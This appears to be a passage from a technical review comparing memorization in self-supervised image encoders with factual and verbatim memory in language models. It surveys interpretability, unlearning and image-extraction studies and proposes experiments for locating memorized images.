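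An encoder can place photographs of the tower together even if it has never seen them, so this isn't evidence of instance memorization either. The studies of joined models did not test whether the encoder had trained on the particular pictures in the questions, so we can infer very little about its memory for single images from the models' successes and failures.

A joined model could still test that memory if the answer could come only from the encoder. For example, researchers could crop the water from a photograph of a dam on which a pure encoder has trained, and ask the joined model what stood beside it. The language model has not trained on the photograph, and the researchers can train the connector on other pictures. They would also need a reference encoder that had not trained on the photograph, with its own connector trained in the same way. This would be the déjà vu test with a language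 model in place of the labelled pictures. Unlike the original test, it would let researchers choose which attribute to ask about. They could ask about the same patch of water twice, once for the kind of object beside it and once for that object's colour, and check whether both answers were right.

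## Is a memorized image more like a fact or like a memorized passage of text?

The objection compares a memorized photograph with a stored fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. But language models also memorize passages, and some can continue the opening of a software licence or a famous novel word for word. If a photograph is more like a passage, then memorized images are not the counterpart of stored facts, as the objection claims, but the lack of recall would not be the reason.

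### Four marks of a stored fact

Researchers have no agreed checklist for telling a stored fact from a stored string of words. The experiments on factual recall suggest four marks.

1. The model learned it from many differently worded sources.
2. The cue can select among several relations, so different questions about one subject get different answers.
3. The model still gives the right answer when someone rewords the question.
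4. The model can combine it with other facts, for example to work out which state the Space Needle is in from its city.

Language models can answer questions about a fact much more reliably when their training text states it in several ways. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small language models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, a model could predict the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person, each with its sentences in random order, it answered 96.6 percent correctly.

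Probes on the model's vectors suggest why. With one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer correctly only about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer, where it was almost always correct. The model had attached the employer to the preceding details rather than to the person's name. With five varied biographies, the probe was almost always correct even before the text gave any of those details.

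Varied sources are not strictly necessary. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. But variety also helps in more natural text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about invented events and found that news articles, blog posts and other varied documents taught the details better than terse lists did. When invented material made up half or all of the training text instead of 5 percent, the models seemed to memorize it word for word without learning to generalize from it.

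### Does a memorized photograph have these marks?

A memorized image comes from a single source. An encoder trains on hundreds of views of a photograph, but they all show the same scene at the same moment. The SSLMem score also excludes anything the encoder could learn from other pictures. A fact found in a thousand articles would score low on a similar test that left out one article, because a language model could still learn it from the others.

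Cropping does provide some variety, because each crop shows some parts of the photograph without the rest. Training makes the encoder's representations of two random crops more similar. This is arguably more like shuffling the sentences of a biography than repeating it, and shuffling alone can greatly improve accuracy. In one comparison by Allen-Zhu and Li, accuracy was 4.4 percent with one random order of the six sentences and 70 percent with five random orders. However, they contrast rewriting with cropping and flipping images, and say that cropping and flipping promote general features over pure memorization.

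Nobody has tested whether a cue can select among several relations in a stored photograph. In the déjà vu experiment, the cue was a crop of water, which did not indicate whether to recall the kind of object or its colour.

The photograph has the third mark only in a weak sense. The effect of training carries over to new random crops and recolourings, but the encoder was trained on these kinds of change. A closer equivalent of rewording would be another photograph of the same dam, taken on another day from another bank. If a crop of water from the new photograph also led the encoder to dams, but did not lead a reference encoder to them, the encoder would have learned something about the place and not only about one picture.

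There is no evidence that a pure encoder can combine what it stored about one photograph with what it stored about another. A model that joins an image encoder to a language model can give the year the Eiffel Tower opened when shown a picture of it, but the year comes from the language model.

### How a language model recites a passage

In a common test of verbatim memorization, researchers take 64 consecutive tokens from the training text, give the model the first 32, and have it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step. The passage counts as memorized if the model produces the remaining 32 tokens exactly. Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of open models with public training data.

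A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorized it. If the prefix counts from 1 to 10, any competent model will continue with 11. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) therefore separates passages that a model recalls from those it guesses because the prefix largely determines the rest. This distinction resembles the one between memory and correlation in the déjà vu experiment.

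Dentan and colleagues were revising an earlier scheme from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), which divided memorized passages into those with more than five copies in the training data (recitation), those that follow a predictable pattern (reconstruction) and the rest (recollection). To compare the schemes, they trained small pattern-recognition networks to sort passages using only the model's attention weights. The score for the hardest category was 64.7 out of 100 with the earlier scheme, which has a fourth category for passages that are not memorized, and 89.0 with three categories (guessed, recalled and not memorized). Sorting into three categories is easier than sorting into four, but the best three-category scheme still scored higher than the best four-category one after a correction for chance, 83.6 to 63.7.

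Dentan and colleagues found that guessing relied on direct links to the prefix in the lower layers, such as repeated phrases. Recall relied more on the top layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. This differs from the standard account of factual recall, in which attention carries an attribute from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. But they examined only attention, so their results don't show what the MLPs store.

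### Why a passage is not one stored association

One simple theory is that the prefix is a key and the whole continuation is its value, just as an MLP can map the Space Needle to Seattle. If so, every word of the continuation should depend on the prefix. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by activation patching. While a model was reciting, they replaced one vector in the prefix with a vector from random text and checked whether the next token changed.

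Only some tokens changed, and the proportion that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket, as in any other text. Huang and colleagues conclude that no representation of the prefix encodes the whole passage. The experiment is not decisive, because replacing one vector at a time could miss information that several vectors share.

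They also compared two versions of a model with 160 million weights, whose further training differed only in whether the data included the passages. The version trained without the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly. For the other tokens, the researchers copied internal vectors from the version that had memorized the passages into the version that had not. This could make the second version produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers also worked when the second version processed the copied vectors with its own attention or MLP weights. So recitation relies heavily on ordinary language ability, and memory supplies the words that this ability could not predict.

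Each recited word also becomes part of the cue for the next, so reciting a passage is more like a chain of cued recalls than a single one. Starting the chain seems harder than continuing it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found that the parts of a model that can start a memorized passage can also continue it, but that some parts can only continue it. Recalling a fact with a one-word answer has no separate starting and continuing stages.

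### How training builds and erodes a passage

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorized passages through the training of Pythia models. They broke down the effect of each part of a training update on the model's loss for a passage:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × cos θ,

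where θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the loss fastest. An update that points the right way has a positive cosine and improves the model's prediction of the passage. One at right angles has no effect.

In a model with 1 billion weights, the cosine between a passage and the update from training on it was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for rarer memorized passages, and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorize. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to undo the memory of the frequent passages but on average barely affected the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues suggest that frequent passages need repetition because other training keeps overwriting them. The strongest effects were in the lower layers and the MLPs.

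These results come from only 32 passages per group and from simulated updates. They also seem to conflict with Dentan and colleagues' finding that rare passages do not form a distinct type. Both could be right, since passages with different training histories might still produce the same attention patterns. Some supposedly rare passages may also not be rare. Huang and colleagues inspected memorized passages with low counts and found that they were templates, predictable sequences or slight variants of other texts.

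Eichin and colleagues could stop models with up to 1 billion weights from reciting the sampled passages by intervening on a single attention head. The head affected many unrelated passages, so it is more likely part of a mechanism they share than the place where they are stored.

### Facts between recitation and reasoning

The most direct comparison of facts and passages comes from an experiment that damaged memory for both at once. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split MLP weight matrices into components and ranked them by curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss rises when a component changes, averaged over many texts. A component used for many texts ranks high, while one that matters greatly to only a few ranks low because changing it does not affect the loss on the rest.

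They then removed low-ranking components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The table shows how much of the model's original performance remained.

| Task | Performance remaining |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

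Facts were much more robust than passages but less robust than reasoning, and their robustness varied widely. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on more common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. A rare fact may therefore depend on narrowly used weights, much as a passage does.

Merullo and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer. They had trained it to classify ImageNet pictures, 10 percent of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorizing them. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5 percent of these pictures, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. So memorized images and memorized passages both relied on components that few other items use. However, this network was trained on labels, so the result might not extend to a pure encoder.

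### Three ways to make the comparison

The best argument for comparing memorized images to facts is that both can involve an arbitrary link. Nothing about a patch of water implies a dam, just as nothing about the words "Space Needle" implies Seattle. In later work on localization, Wang and colleagues also found more memorization in the MLPs of vision transformers than in attention, and MLPs are important for facts too. And a fact that appeared in only one training document would lack the first mark, just as a photograph does. But the link in the déjà vu experiment is about one particular picture, whereas a fact about the Space Needle is the same whichever text the model learned it from.

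The strongest evidence that a memorized image is like a memorized passage is that the same definition of memorization works for both. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applies to text an adapted version of Feldman's definition, which also underlies SSLMem. Its score is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly after training with the document, minus the share after training without it. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per collection of text, each on a random quarter of the documents. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, while two almost identical reports about stock options each scored about 0.04. Atypical photographs likewise score highest on SSLMem. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that photographs are like passages, but their results support the comparison.

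The definition selects a different set of passages from the test of reciting 32 tokens. A model may recite a software licence perfectly, but if the training data contains a thousand copies, removing one changes almost nothing, so the licence's score is near zero. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* suggests that memorization under this definition is likely to dominate among rare passages. A memorized photograph is therefore more like an obscure news report than a famous speech.

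A memorized image, though, has been repeated many times in training, unlike a report that a model was trained on only once. Wang and colleagues trained their encoders for 300 to 600 passes through the data, and Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60. Huang and colleagues found that after a single exposure, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a new passage.

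An image encoder may also keep much less of a photograph than a language model keeps of a passage, because training rewards the encoder for ignoring whatever differs between views of an image but rewards the language model for predicting the exact next token. A language model can reproduce a passage from more than one prompt. Huang and colleagues tested three methods of making a small model forget passages. After two of them, the model still reproduced 22 percent of the passages in full from the original prompts, and 56 percent when the researchers tried about a thousand shifted or slightly reworded prompts per passage. The third method held up better against the new prompts but often made the model repeat itself.

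A third possibility is to pair facts with general visual knowledge, such as what a badger looks like or which objects often appear near water. An encoder learns this knowledge from many photographs and can apply it to new ones, so it has the first and third marks of a fact. Different probes can also extract different properties from the same vector, which gives it something like the second mark if the choice of probe counts as part of the cue.

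Some of this knowledge is still unlike a fact about the Space Needle. The association between sea turtles and water is a general pattern, closer to what a language model learns about which words go together. Knowledge of what the Eiffel Tower looks like is more similar to a fact about the Space Needle, because it concerns one particular object and can't be inferred from other towers.

It makes more sense to compare memorized photographs with memorized passages than with facts, because a network learns each photograph or passage from one source. Facts are better compared with general visual knowledge, since a network learns both from many sources.

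### Episodic and semantic memory

In 1972, the psychologist Tulving drew a related distinction between episodic memory, which holds events from a person's own past, and semantic memory, which holds facts, concepts and knowledge of language. Remembering a trip to Paris is episodic, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France is semantic. Zhang and colleagues say this distinction inspired their measure, and that they would like language models to acquire semantic memory but avoid episodic memory. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) also describes language models' knowledge of facts as semantic memory.

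The original definition of episodic memory included memories with little story to them. An encyclopedia entry from Salem Press gives the example of remembering that the word "August" was on a list in an experiment. Asking whether a photograph was in an encoder's training set seems to be the same kind of question. But Tulving explains in *Episodic Memory* that the definition later shifted from materials and tasks to the self, a subjective sense of time and the awareness of re-experiencing the past, none of which the tests on encoders show.

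*Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical checklist of five properties that distinguish episodic memory from other kinds. The table's columns on human memory follow that paper, and the other two columns apply the checklist to the evidence above.

| Property | Human episodic | Human semantic | Memorized passage | Memorized photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts long-term | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
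| Available for explicit reasoning | Yes | Yes | Often not | No |
| Learned from one exposure | Yes | No | Rarely, if ever | Not shown |
| Specific to one instance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linked to when, where and why | Yes | No | No | No |

Memorized passages and photographs have similar profiles, which is another reason to pair them, but they resemble episodic memory mainly in being specific to one instance. A person with an episodic memory has some idea of when the event happened. An encoder's weights change a little with every batch, and training doesn't require it to record when it saw an image. Researchers trace a memory to one photograph by training another encoder without that photograph, so the information about the source comes from their experiment rather than the encoder's memory.

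Language models keep a faint trace of when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, with random strings in place of people's names. A linear probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, even for names the probe had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier set again, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the probe's scale. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

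This signal is closer to a sense that something is recent than to a memory of an occasion, and it also depends on how much the model trained on each set. If an image encoder has a similar signal, it could at most roughly indicate how recently a photograph appeared in training. A photograph that appeared 600 times also leaves no single occasion for the encoder to remember.

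## Which interpretability methods suit each kind of memory?

Causal tracing restores clean vectors to a corrupted run of a language model. It requires a cue to corrupt, a target answer, and a score that rises as the model recovers that answer. The Space Needle prompt meets all three requirements because the model assigns a probability to "Seattle". With a pure image encoder, researchers can corrupt a photograph of a swan, but the encoder gives no answer to score. To locate the encoder's memory of the photograph, they have to measure something else or attach an output to the encoder.

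### Measuring memory layer by layer

In their work on localization, Wang and colleagues chose to measure something else. Their LayerMem applies the normalized form of SSLMem to the vectors that leave a particular layer. If L is the average distance between an image's views at that layer, f the encoder that trained on the image and g the reference encoder, the image's score is

(L(g) − L(f)) / (L(g) + L(f)),

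and LayerMem is the average score over a sample of images.

Suppose the views of the swan on the kitchen floor are 1.1 apart in g and 0.9 apart in f after layer 5, and 1.2 and 0.8 apart after layer 6. The scores are 0.2/2 = 0.1 for layer 5 and 0.4/2 = 0.2 for layer 6. Part of layer 6's score comes from earlier layers, because the vectors it received were already closer together in f than in g. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the increase in score from one layer to the next, which here is 0.1.

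In a small ResNet trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.091 after the first convolutional layer to 0.308 after the eighth, with each layer adding about 0.03. The projector added only 0.008, which fits Meehan and colleagues' finding that SimCLR's backbone shows about as much déjà vu as its projector. The most memorized images varied by layer, with the last two layers sharing 94 of their top 100 and the first and last sharing only 16.

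To check the method, Wang and colleagues swapped layers between an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on STL-10. Swapping the layers that had added most to the score lowered linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 the most. This is reasonable evidence that these layers had adapted to their own training dataset, but linear probes can't distinguish memory for single images from features that suit the whole dataset.

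### Do MLPs store more than attention?

The comparison with language models relies on results for a small vision transformer that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 as a masked autoencoder. In the last of its 12 blocks, the score was 0.281 after the attention sublayer and 0.303 after the MLP.

These two scores are not very informative on their own. The score accumulates through the network and the MLP comes after attention in every block, so the MLP would be expected to score higher. Attention in block 12 also scores higher than the MLP in block 11. The increase at each sublayer is more informative. From the second block to the last, each MLP added between 0.011 and 0.023, and each attention sublayer added between 0.006 and 0.009. In total, the MLPs added about 0.19 and attention about 0.09.

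But an MLP in a standard transformer block also has about twice as many weights as the attention sublayer, so the two memorized about equally per weight. The number of weights doesn't fully explain memorization, since the layer that added the most in the small ResNet had half as many weights as either of the two layers after it. A fairer test would use vision transformers whose MLPs and attention sublayers are the same size, which nobody seems to have tried.

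LayerMem also differs from the language-model evidence in that it measures a change in distances, whether or not anything later in the network uses that change. Meng and colleagues measured how restoring MLP outputs at a subject's name affected the probability of an answer. The closest parallel is Eichin and colleagues' finding that training on a memorized passage improved the model's prediction of it mainly through the MLPs, where the effect was about twice as large as for passages in the control groups.

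That parallel does not extend to layer depth. In the Pythia models that Eichin and colleagues studied, memorization was strongest in the lower layers, while in the vision transformer the later blocks added the most. Researchers also disagree about which layers matter in language models. Dentan and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked memorized passages to the lower layers, and another that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers.

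MLPs contribute more than attention in both kinds of network, but in encoders the difference is about what we would expect from the MLPs' size. The similarity therefore only weakly supports the view that memorized images are the counterpart of stored facts.

### Units that respond to one picture

A second score, UnitMem, looks for memory in single units, meaning neurons or the channels of a convolutional layer. Wang and colleagues pass about ten random views of each training image through the encoder and average the unit's activation over them. They then compare the image that activates the unit most with the average of all the others:

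UnitMem = (highest − average of the rest) / (highest + average of the rest).

If a unit's activation is 9 for the swan and averages 1 for other pictures, its score is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A unit whose activation peaks at 3 for one picture and averages 2 for the rest scores only 0.2.

High-scoring units appeared throughout the network. With only the 50 most memorized images, the units Wang and colleagues examined had an average score of 0.507 in the first layer of the small ResNet and 0.522 in the last. With the 50 least memorized, the averages were 0.235 and 0.248. Memory for one image can also involve several units. The top tenth of units in the last layer had just 15 favourite images between them, and the image with the highest SSLMem score was the favourite of five units.

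Training with labels changes this pattern. Wang and colleagues compared UnitMem with a similar score for whole categories, in a network trained with SimCLR and another trained to classify the same pictures. In every layer of the SimCLR network, most units responded more selectively to single pictures than to categories. The classifier's early layers showed this tendency only slightly, and most units in its later layers responded to categories.

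CLIP, which learns from captions, falls between the two. According to *Captured by Captions*, its early neurons respond to groups of pictures and its later ones to single pictures, and its text encoder contributes more to memorization than its image encoder. Pairs with wrong or imprecise captions scored highest on CLIPMem, averaging 0.586 compared with 0.440 for pairs with correct captions. An incorrect caption is hard to infer, so the model has to memorize the pair. Findings about where classifiers or CLIP-type models store memorized data therefore may not hold for pure encoders.

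UnitMem's formula includes no reference encoder, which is a serious weakness. A unit that detects kitchen floors will score highly if only one picture in the sample shows a kitchen floor, even if training on that picture changed nothing. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem with pictures of cars, trucks and planes, nearly all of which have wheels. A wheel detector would respond to almost all of them and get a low score. Some units still scored highly, so wheels can't explain their scores, though a rarer feature, such as an unusual colour, still could.

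### Deleting a memory and planting one

One way to check a claim about where a language model stores a memorized text is to switch off the neurons that supposedly hold it and see whether the model can still produce the text. Wang and colleagues ruled out this deletion test for encoders because an encoder has no task of its own on which performance could drop. They instead used an injection test, in which researchers plant a memory in a known place and see whether the localization method finds it.

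They started with an encoder trained by SimSiam, since SimCLR can't train on a single picture without others to compare it with. In the last convolutional layer, they chose the unit with the strongest response to any picture and another that had not responded to some test pictures. They then trained the encoder further on a single picture from the test set.

| Extra passes | Score of the strongest unit | Score of the silent unit |
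|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.754 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.792 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.814 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.826 | 0.0109 |

Wang and colleagues report that the other units' scores did not change, but the test is weaker than it sounds. Their software couldn't train a single unit, so they trained the whole layer, and we know only that the new memory is somewhere in that layer. The silent unit also barely responded after 1,000 passes, although it reached 0.081 when each batch contained 300 copies of a picture.

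The starting score of 0.754 is more troubling. Wang and colleagues chose the test picture because it already activated the first unit most strongly. Their description suggests that they used that picture as the unit's top activation when they calculated the starting score. If so, a unit can score 0.754 because of a picture the encoder has never trained on, and a high UnitMem score would then show that a unit is selective, but not that it has memorized anything.

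A deletion test for encoders seems possible, though it remains untested. One could switch off the units that respond most to the swan and measure the distance between its views again. If those units hold the memory, the distance should rise towards the reference encoder's, while distances for other training pictures should hardly change. Wang and colleagues switched off units, but they measured the damage with linear probes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.4 percent to 53.0 percent without the highest-scoring tenth of units in each layer, to 58.1 percent without a random tenth and to 62.6 percent without the lowest-scoring tenth. High-scoring units are evidently useful, but probe accuracy doesn't show whether they hold particular pictures.

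Researchers can test a change to an image generator by counting the training pictures it still reproduces. In *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) used UnitMem to rank neurons in VAR-d30, then halved the weights of the top 10 percent in the first layer of each MLP. This reduced the number of pictures they could extract from 672 to 110, with only a small loss of image quality. In RAR-XXL, changing the top 5 percent reduced the number from 75 to 26 but damaged quality more. The main results compare each changed model only with the original. Weakening the same number of random neurons would show how much of the drop is specific to the neurons UnitMem picks out.

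*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter injection test for language models. The researchers planted personal details of 1,200 invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the weights in most of the network. When the training text was about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. Ordinary text could change all the weights, which kept the models' general abilities almost intact.

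This lets researchers test localization methods against weights already known to hold the memory. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure on an encoder yet, but it should work with groups of photographs in place of people, and would show whether UnitMem or LayerMem identifies the right weights.

### Projecting a vision transformer into its classes

Researchers can read a language model's internal vectors by multiplying them by its output matrix, as if each layer were the last. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig did the same for networks trained to label pictures. Such a network ends with a matrix E that has one row for each category, and it scores the categories by computing E·x for its final vector x. The researchers multiplied E by the vectors for image patches in every layer.

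Suppose the row for swans is (1, 0) and the row for teapots is (0, 1). A patch vector of (0.3, 0.5) in an early layer scores higher for teapots, while (0.9, 0.2) in a late layer scores higher for swans. In the standard network studied most closely, the correct category out of 1,000 ranked first for 61 percent of patch vectors in the last block. The figure fell to 0.12 percent when patches were prevented from attending to one another.

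The method also works on weights. An MLP adds up value vectors, and multiplying E by a value vector gives the categories it favours. In the later blocks, the MLP value vector that best matched a category was usually a closer match than the best attention value vector. MLPs made strong additions in a few late blocks, while attention made weaker ones earlier and at more patches. These results resemble the account of MLPs as key-value memories in language models more closely than any LayerMem can produce, because they show what each value vector contributes to an answer.

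However, the method needs a labelled output layer. The rows of E represent categories such as swans and teapots only because the network was trained on pictures with those labels, so a pure encoder has no such rows. One could train a linear probe on the encoder's embeddings and use the probe's weights as E, but the encoder was not trained to produce vectors that align with those weights. Vilas and colleagues found that linear probes could often identify the category more accurately than their own method in inner layers, but that the probes' scores did not reliably predict which patches mattered for the network's decision.

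Even in a classifier, the projection reveals general knowledge rather than memory for one picture. Vilas and colleagues used pictures that the network had not seen in training. When they removed all the patches showing the object, the correct category still ranked first for 39 percent of the background patches. Since the network could not have remembered these pictures, it must have used correlations, as it would to infer a swan from water. Finding memory would require repeating the measurement on training pictures and comparing the results with those from a reference model.

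### Adapting patching and probes to encoders

Patching works well on vision transformers that have an output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a network fine-tuned to count objects. Copying the vector for a second object into a run on a picture with one object changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, but only when the copying was done in the early layers. Researchers have also patched encoders that match pictures with text, as in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), where the text provides something to compare the picture with.

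For a pure encoder, the score could be the similarity between the embeddings of two views of the same picture. A researcher would pass one view of the swan through the encoder, then run it again with noise added to its patches and one internal vector restored to its original value. The researcher would then measure how far the restoration moved the embedding back towards that of the other view. An encoder might give all very noisy pictures much the same vector, so it would be safer to subtract the average similarity to other pictures.

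This would trace everything the encoder uses to match the views, most of which is general skill. One would therefore have to repeat the procedure in a reference encoder and look for sublayers that have a larger effect in the encoder trained on the swan. Copying vectors from one encoder into the other would require both to have started from the same partly trained model, because networks trained separately usually represent the same content in different ways. Huang and colleagues copied vectors between language models that had started this way.

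The déjà vu test suggests a better score for links between parts of a picture. The cue would be the crop of water, and the score would be its similarity to labelled pictures of dams minus its similarity to other pictures. This provides all three things that causal tracing requires. Researchers could repeat the test with the same crop and labelled pictures in encoder B, which did not train on the photograph, to find the sublayers that supply the memory rather than the correlation between water and dams. None of these experiments has been reported for a pure encoder.

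The choice of score could affect the results. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier research in which the conclusions of activation patching varied substantially with the metric and the method. Researchers define every score for an encoder, so it would be worth trying several.

Probes are simpler to adapt because they need only vectors. Researchers could use a probe to predict the colour of a hidden object from the encoder's vector for a crop of the background. But many backgrounds suggest a colour, so the probe could be right even if the encoder had not memorised the photograph. Researchers would have to compare an encoder trained on the photograph with one that wasn't, train a separate probe for each on other pictures, and measure how much more often the probe was right with the first encoder. Sparse autoencoders, which break vectors into many directions, can also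 be applied to encoders. But a direction that responds to one training picture raises the same doubt as a high UnitMem score, so it too needs a comparison with an encoder that wasn't trained on the picture.

### Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

Even where causal tracing works as intended, its results may not be useful for changing a model. Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose a layer for their editing method, ROME, which alters one MLP matrix to map a subject's key to a new value. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing justifies the choice of layer for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew through its MLPs, then used ROME at different layers to replace each true answer with a false one.

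They measured an edit's success as

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

where both probabilities are those of the false answer. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should succeed most where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

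These figures partly reflect ROME's high success in almost every layer. Its average success was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing results were related to success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

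One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the part of the model that stores it. If information about the Space Needle passes through ten layers on its way to the answer, changing any of them might turn "Seattle" into "Paris". *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked for the MLPs that add the attribute, instead of the components that most affect the output. The researchers trained probes on each layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probes suddenly improved. They then retrained only the MLPs in those layers to change the model's answer.

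These edits held up better than others when Guo and colleagues asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. Edits in places chosen by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than edits to the whole model, or did worse. So Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing, but disagree that localization in general is useless for editing.

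Experiments on models with planted memories support the same conclusion. Boglioni and colleagues found that current methods for removing information mostly changed the wrong weights, even when the models stopped giving the answers, and attacks could then bring the answers back. When the researchers specified which weights a simple method should change, it removed the information much more thoroughly. But they had confined each memory to 5 percent of the weights in advance. Ordinary training might spread a fact more widely, and Hochman and colleagues found more than one path to the answer for most facts.

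Where a fact is stored thus seems to matter more for erasing it than for overriding it. Its location may still not be enough to decide which weights to change. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as only one input to that choice, and allows the choice to change during the process.

### Many routes to one image

Some methods for removing memorized pictures from diffusion models assume that a small set of weights is responsible for each picture. Two of them, NeMo and Wanda, find the parts of the network that respond to the picture's caption and set the weights there to zero. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether this really removes the pictures from Stable Diffusion.

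A text encoder turns each caption into vectors before the diffusion model uses it. Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted these vectors directly, in 50 small steps, to make the pruned model produce the training picture. The table shows how many pictures the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

| | With the original caption | With adjusted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized pictures, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
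| Memorized pictures, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Pictures the original model had not memorized | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because the search uses the picture itself, and could in principle have put the picture into the vectors. Evidently 50 steps were too few for that. The search needed more than 500 steps to reproduce an arbitrary picture reliably.

For one memorized picture, Kowalczuk and colleagues then started the search from 100 random points, and all 100 searches succeeded. The resulting vectors were far apart and produced activations about as different as those for the captions of unrelated memorized pictures. When they used these activations to choose which weights to prune with Wanda, the weights selected for any two searches overlapped by less than 60 percent in most layers. They conclude that the memory is not local. But they compared activations at the first step of generation,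 so the different vectors might still lead to a shared store later on.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*. They studied the heads in the attention layers through which a diffusion model draws on the caption. They scored each head as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its attention with the caption and without one. For memorized pictures, a few heads in the first four of these layers had unusually high scores.

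They suppressed the caption-dependent part of the output from the top three heads in each of those four layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average similarity between the generated and training pictures fell from 0.51 to 0.16, and the score for how well pictures matched their captions fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Suppressing heads in the other 12 layers reduced similarity less, to 0.22, and harmed caption matching more, lowering that score to 0.19. In a separate test that weakened whole heads, weakening the lowest-scoring ones had almost no effect.

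The two results are compatible if the heads carry the cue to the memory but do not contain the memory itself. Lian and colleagues evaluated their method with captions known to trigger memorized pictures, and NeMo and Wanda also did well on that kind of test. A more convincing test would suppress the heads and then search for other vectors that bring the picture back. Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they stopped trying to locate the memories and retrained the whole model against such vectors. Afterwards, the search recovered only 2 percent of the memorized pictures, and general image quality was no worse.

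An encoder could hide a memory in the same way. If a crop of water no longer leads to dams after someone switches off a few units, another crop of the same photograph still might. Researchers should therefore test any claim to have located or removed the memory with many crops, including some found by searching for those that best trigger it.

The table matches methods to each kind of memory, including the proposals for encoders that are still untested.

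| Memory | Question | Method | Control | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in a language model | Which parts supply the answer? | Activation patching, scored by the answer's probability | Patches at random positions | Finds parts that affect the answer but are poor places to edit |
| Familiarity of a training image | Which layers bring its views together? | LayerMem | Encoder trained without the image | Later layers inherit the scores of earlier ones |
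| Single units in an encoder | Which units respond to one image? | UnitMem | Same score for unseen images (proposed) | Mistakes a rare feature for memory |
| Link between parts of an image | Which parts of the encoder connect water to the dam? | Patching, scored by similarity to labelled pictures (untested) | Same crop in a reference encoder | Mistakes correlation for memory |
| Image that a generator can reproduce | Which weights or heads does it need? | Pruning or suppression | Search for other cues | Blocks one cue and leaves the image in place |
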